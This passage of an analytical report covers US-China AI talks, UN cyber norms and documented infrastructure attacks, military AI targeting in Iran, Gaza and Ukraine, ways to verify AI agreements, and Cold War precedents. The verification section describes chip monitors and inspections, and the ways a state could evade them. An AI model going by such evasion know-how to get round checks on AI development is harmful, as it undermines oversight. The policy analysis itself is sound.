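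China has been building its own coalition. Roytburg reports that in July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none a major Western democracy. In September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council against using safety as a reason to keep technology from other countries. It plainly meant the chip controls. American officials consider the controls a security measure, so the two governments disagree about which actions reduce the danger and which are part of the contest.

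### Whether the talk is empty

A sceptic can build a strong case from Trump's own remarks. On the morning of the Washington talks, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Justice Department). Hours later Xi, standing next to him, called for human control. Four days after the summit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he praised minimum guardrails but also spoke against strong regulation.

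The rest of the year's events fit the sceptic's case too. The May summit produced no text on AI, there is no public record of the November round of talks, and the channel has no published procedure. The one agreement that concerns weapons is documented only in American accounts. Both governments also gain from sounding responsible. Trump can answer critics at home who want him to address the risks of AI, and Xi can appear as the reasonable leader while Chinese companies carry on as before. At the Shenzhen meeting, a three-way session with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, produced general language on nuclear risks but no specific steps, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

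The opposing argument is that the rivalry makes a channel more necessary. China and the United States each expect the other to attack, so a misunderstanding between them, such as taking a software accident for an attack, is both more likely and more dangerous. Britain and the United States don't need a special channel to prevent this, because they already talk constantly and neither expects the other to attack. Cold War hotlines connected enemies for the same reason. On this view, the chip controls are not evidence against the channel. Bessent made this point when he said that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

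A channel also requires much less trust than an arms-control agreement. The United States could fall behind if it slowed its AI development and China didn't, but it would lose very little by answering a message about a port, even if China never answered one in return. Wang Zichen, a Chinese analyst at the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He could be expected to welcome the summit, but working-level contact does matter, because duty officers can keep using a telephone line after presidents change their minds.

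A crisis channel works only if the other side answers. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in 2022, after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. China has tended to treat such contacts as a sign of good relations and to withdraw them when relations are bad, which is when the United States mainly wants them. An AI channel that closed in a crisis over Taiwan would be unavailable when a false accusation could do the most harm.

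The sceptic is therefore mostly right about the Shenzhen understanding, which so far restrains nobody, but too quick to dismiss the channel. Others have proposed much more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways to verify them and a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with part of the alert system, probably because that is the easiest step.

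Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make useful progress there without giving up any weapon or chip. Each government could name the office that answers the channel. The two could then agree on two or three examples of incidents that require a message, and have their staff practise with a case like the port. On military AI, they could publish Bessent's sentence in both countries' accounts of the meeting, as they did in 2024 with the sentence on nuclear weapons. If China left the sentence out a second time, other governments would have good reason to doubt that China had agreed to it.

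## Whether these commitments change what states do

Almost none of these agreements provides for inspectors, so outsiders learn about compliance from investigators, leaks and governments' own admissions. The record is longest for the UN cyber norms, which date from 2015.

### Attacks on critical infrastructure

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) attributes the attack to Sandworm, a group that Western governments consider part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denies carrying out such attacks.

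On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, someone attacked Poland's energy sector, including at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by the national response team CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. At the farms, the attackers got through firewalls that required only a password, then used default passwords to load corrupted software onto the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines kept running. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program designed to wipe the computers.

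CERT Polska blamed the attack on a group linked to Centre 16 of Russia's FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed it to a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026). ESET suspected Sandworm, so the experts disagreed about which Russian service was responsible. *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'* (Ormiston, 2026) notes that Moscow has consistently denied accusations against Centre 16.

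In July 2026 Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 and announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. This seems inconsistent with CERT Polska's findings, in which the half-million figure refers to heating customers and losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. In *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's foreign policy chief called on Russia to respect the UN norms. The accusers could therefore appeal to a standard that Russia had also accepted, but they could have imposed sanctions without it.

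Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its closest intelligence partners link to the Chinese state, by contrast mostly waited after breaking in. In mid-2021 it began entering networks in Guam and the mainland United States, including those of utilities and transport companies. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) cites Microsoft's medium-confidence assessment that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. According to The Record, a Chinese government agency called Volt Typhoon a "misinformation campaign" and blamed a ransomware gang.

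Even after its exposure and an American crackdown, Volt Typhoon built a new covert network, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks.

China makes the same accusation against the United States. In August 2026, while rejecting separate American hacking charges, its foreign ministry said the US National Security Agency had prepared to disrupt China's National Time Service Center, and that Washington had never responded (Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*). Neither operation clearly violates the norm on critical infrastructure, even though preparations of this kind worry both governments most. An intruder who only maintains access to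 a water company's network for three years has arguably neither damaged it nor impaired its use.

The United States came close to claiming an operation of its own. During the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power. President Trump credited "a certain expertise" that the United States has, and the top US general mentioned effects provided by Cyber Command. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* relays a New York Times report in which unnamed officials said cyberattacks had cut the power. But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes bullet holes and explosive damage at three or more substations, which experts thought could explain the outage without any hacking. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyberattack. *Layered Ambiguity*,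 from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that governments rarely advertise such operations. Trump's remark suggests that he saw little political risk in hinting that the United States had cut power in a foreign capital.

Restraint is hard to find in these cases. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, argues that states flout the norms so routinely that this behavior may undermine confidence in the whole process. He thinks that planting access in foreign infrastructure was a worse problem in 2025 than in 2015. One reason he gives is that the diplomats who negotiate the norms do not run the operations. Intelligence agencies and armed forces defend their own interests inside government, and in some countries they ignore the diplomats.

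States might still have behaved worse without the norms. Nobody can observe the attacks that governments considered and rejected, and public cases are a biased sample because they include only discovered operations. The norms' effect on joint responses is easier to see, although the EU and Britain had other reasons to act together against Russia, including the war in Ukraine.

None of the three cases is known to have depended on AI. In Poland, the attackers seem to have used simple automation that damaged devices in order of their network addresses. It stopped when it failed on one device. An AI agent might have looked for another way in, which would have made the same breach of the norms more destructive.

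### AI in three wars

For military AI, the best-documented case is the American and Israeli war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the military as saying the tools help it "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds".

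Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and can prepare targets weeks ahead, so this average doesn't show how long an officer had to check each target. In June a senior Pentagon official said the military had also used Grok, the general-purpose model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

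On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Nine months later, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

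It is therefore unclear how much AI contributed. If an old database listed the school as a military building, analysts working by hand could have made the same mistake. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thinks having someone check the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

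The United States promised training and auditable records in its 2023 declaration, but other governments that endorsed it can't tell whether US officers received that training or what the records contain.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, predates all of these texts. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) traces the software's use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. During a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the commander on the ground called in an attack. The survivor said he and two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi found no evidence that early use of the software in Somalia reduced civilian harm, although the military keeps secret which strikes the software contributed to.

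The Israeli military has publicly described a system used in Gaza, Habsora ("the Gospel"), that quickly recommends targets for analysts to review. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a second system, Lavender. Six intelligence officers told him that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Israel has not endorsed the REAIM texts, so the dispute is about whether its officers followed humanitarian law, not whether Israel kept a voluntary commitment.

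The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on autonomous weapons. Both sides use drones that a pilot aims at a target and that software then steers the rest of the way if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukrainian officials openly promote this. There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. A Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had done so on a small scale, and Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Neither claim is ideal evidence, since the first comes from a seller and the second from an enemy. Jamming explains the trend toward autonomy better than any diplomatic text does, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval is useless when the pilot can't reach it.

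### Looking for a changed policy

A voluntary agreement could matter without stopping an attack if it led governments to rewrite their laws, weapons reviews or purchasing rules. The most thorough search for such an effect, Pawlak and Rupp's *A UN Effect?* (2026), identified 55 EU measures that put the eleven cyber norms into practice, including rules on protecting critical infrastructure.

The number is little evidence that the UN norms caused these measures, because Pawlak and Rupp counted any measure that matched a norm's aims, whether or not officials had the norm in mind. They found that the EU rarely presents these measures as carrying out the norms, and it would surely have wanted to protect its power grids anyway. They also found that the EU had put positive duties, such as protecting its own infrastructure, into practice more readily than prohibitions. Their study leaves out national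 measures, and the member states control the armies and intelligence services that might attack another country's grid. It therefore can't show whether any European government refrained from such attacks.

The clearest results of the norms are documents about them. ASEAN has published a checklist for carrying them out, and the EU prepared an account of its efforts for the UN meeting in July 2026. A checklist has some value because it can help an official who has to design a national response team from scratch.

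There appears to be no well-documented case of a government cancelling, delaying or retesting a weapon because of a voluntary international text on military AI. In the American case, national policy shaped the international text, since much of the 2023 declaration came from the Pentagon's existing rules. NATO's review board is a better example of change because the alliance created it to apply its principles, though members don't have to use the board's tools.

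No study seems to have tested whether shared-risk language or voluntary texts on AI change what governments do, but there is a little evidence on public opinion. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Before asking about military AI and cooperation with China, they showed randomly chosen groups different messages. People who read about the risks of a US-China arms race were slightly less likely to want more investment in military AI. A message about AI as a threat to all humanity, which is closer to shared-risk framing, had no clear effect on readers' policy preferences. The survey is old, covered one country, and measured opinions right after people had read a short text.

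### Why one state cannot easily check another

Arms inspectors can count missile silos because silos take months to build and are visible from space. A rule that a person must approve every drone strike may be harder to verify, because it can depend on one software setting that an engineer could change within minutes of the inspector leaving.

The inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and later compare it with the software on randomly chosen drones. That would catch a careless cheat, but a state could keep a version without the approval step on a memory card and install it when war starts.

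Observers cannot reliably tell from watching a drone strike whether a person approved it. If a drone hits a tank three seconds after finding it, an observer may suspect that nobody approved the strike, but the army can answer that an officer had approved the target in advance. A slower strike does not prove that a person approved it either, since software can be programmed to delay.

Secrecy is another obstacle. An inspector who reads a drone's targeting software could tell their own army how to disguise its tanks, so both governments may refuse inspections even if they want the rule.

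Most recent work on verification concerns the training and large-scale use of powerful models, which are easier to observe because they require thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely separate ways to check rules on this kind of AI, partly modelled on nuclear inspections. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that defeats one method may still be caught by another. Much of the hardware does not exist yet or needs far more testing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion about the technology, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace it if governments allow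 them.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including who authorised it. The army would keep the record secret but give an outside body its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If a strike were later disputed, the army could hand over the record and investigators could check it against the fingerprint.

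| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features and attached monitors | Large training runs or deployments that break agreed rules | Small models, and work on chips without monitors |
| Data centre inspections | Undeclared equipment or uses at known sites | Sites that inspectors don't know about |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, including small ones | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |
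| Sealed attack records | Records that someone changed after a strike | Strikes nobody recorded, and approvals given without looking |

Developers can also see some misuse of their own services. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked user had tried to use its model Claude to target US naval forces. Anthropic could not have seen this if the user had been running a downloaded model on their own computers.

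The methods work best on large data centres, but the REAIM texts and the Geneva talks are mostly about how armies use much smaller systems. The first two methods in the table would not detect a targeting program that fits on a drone. A cyber agent is even harder to detect, because an intelligence service can run it on rented servers and delete it the same day.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Critics of voluntary texts think declarations on AI are cheap talk and so will not change what governments do. Whether cheap talk changes behavior depends on what each government wants.

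The two rivals discussed earlier can each test a targeting system fully or skip half the tests. The table shows one state's results on a scale where higher is better.

| What the state does | If the rival tests | If the rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fully | 4 | 0 |
| Skips tests, when a head start is worth little | 3 | 2 |
| Skips tests, when a head start is worth a lot | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the state assigns to its rival testing. Testing is then worth 4*p* on average. When a head start is worth little, skipping the tests is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so testing is better if *p* is above two-thirds. A declaration that raised *p* from 50% to 70% would therefore move the state from skipping to testing, even though nobody could enforce it.

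When a head start is worth a lot, skipping is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. That is more than 4*p* whatever the rival does, so the declaration makes no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña.

The economist Robert Aumann raised a problem in 1990 that applies even to the hopeful case. A state that plans to skip its tests still prefers a careful rival, because its payoff is then 3 instead of 2. It would therefore sign the declaration too, so the rival can learn little about its plans from the signature.

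A signature is better evidence of a government's intentions if it costs the government money. A government that publishes its testing rules and hires instructors has spent money that one planning to cheat would rather save. By that measure, other states can learn slightly more from an endorsement of the 2026 REAIM text than from an endorsement of the 2023 text, because the 2026 text is more concrete.

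Commitments are probably more likely to work against false alarms in nuclear warning systems, where no government gains much from being careless. Planting access in a rival's power grid, so that it can be disrupted later, looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, since each side wants that option whether or not the other has it. If the accusations the United States and China have made against each other are true, their conduct fits this pattern.

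### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

Defenders of voluntary texts often point to the Cold War, when enemies made modest agreements that gave each side a better idea of what to expect. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain why their aircraft were heading towards a damaged US ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an attack.

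The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with harassment between American and Soviet warships. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two countries had also changed in that time, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline.

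These precedents support some of the AI commitments much better than others. They closely fit the UN directory of contact points and the planned US-China channel, because both also let rivals explain themselves without requiring anyone to give up a weapon. They fit the REAIM texts poorly, because a foreign officer cannot see whether an army tested its software in winter, whereas a captain in 1973 could see a Soviet gun turning towards his ship and photograph it for the next annual meeting.

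Neither Cold War agreement had inspectors or penalties, but both were also legally binding, so they are weak evidence for what voluntary texts can do. The rules for encounters at sea and in the air that the United States and China agreed in 2014 are a closer comparison, because they are similar in content but not binding. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

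Legal force may not explain the difference. The Soviet navy sailed the world and wanted protection for its own ships, while China objects to American patrols near its coast and may want their crews to feel unsafe. But there is some evidence that law helps. In a 2007 study of twentieth-century wars between states, the political scientist James Morrow found that armies tended to match each other's conduct, and matched it more closely when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

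The 1972 agreement might be most useful as a model for rules about what machines visibly do. For example, two navies could agree to keep their drone boats at least 500 metres from each other's warships. Either navy could check this by radar, without knowing whether a sailor or a program was steering. Such a rule would not cover software used in an office to pick targets for an air force, and it would not protect a school on an outdated target list.
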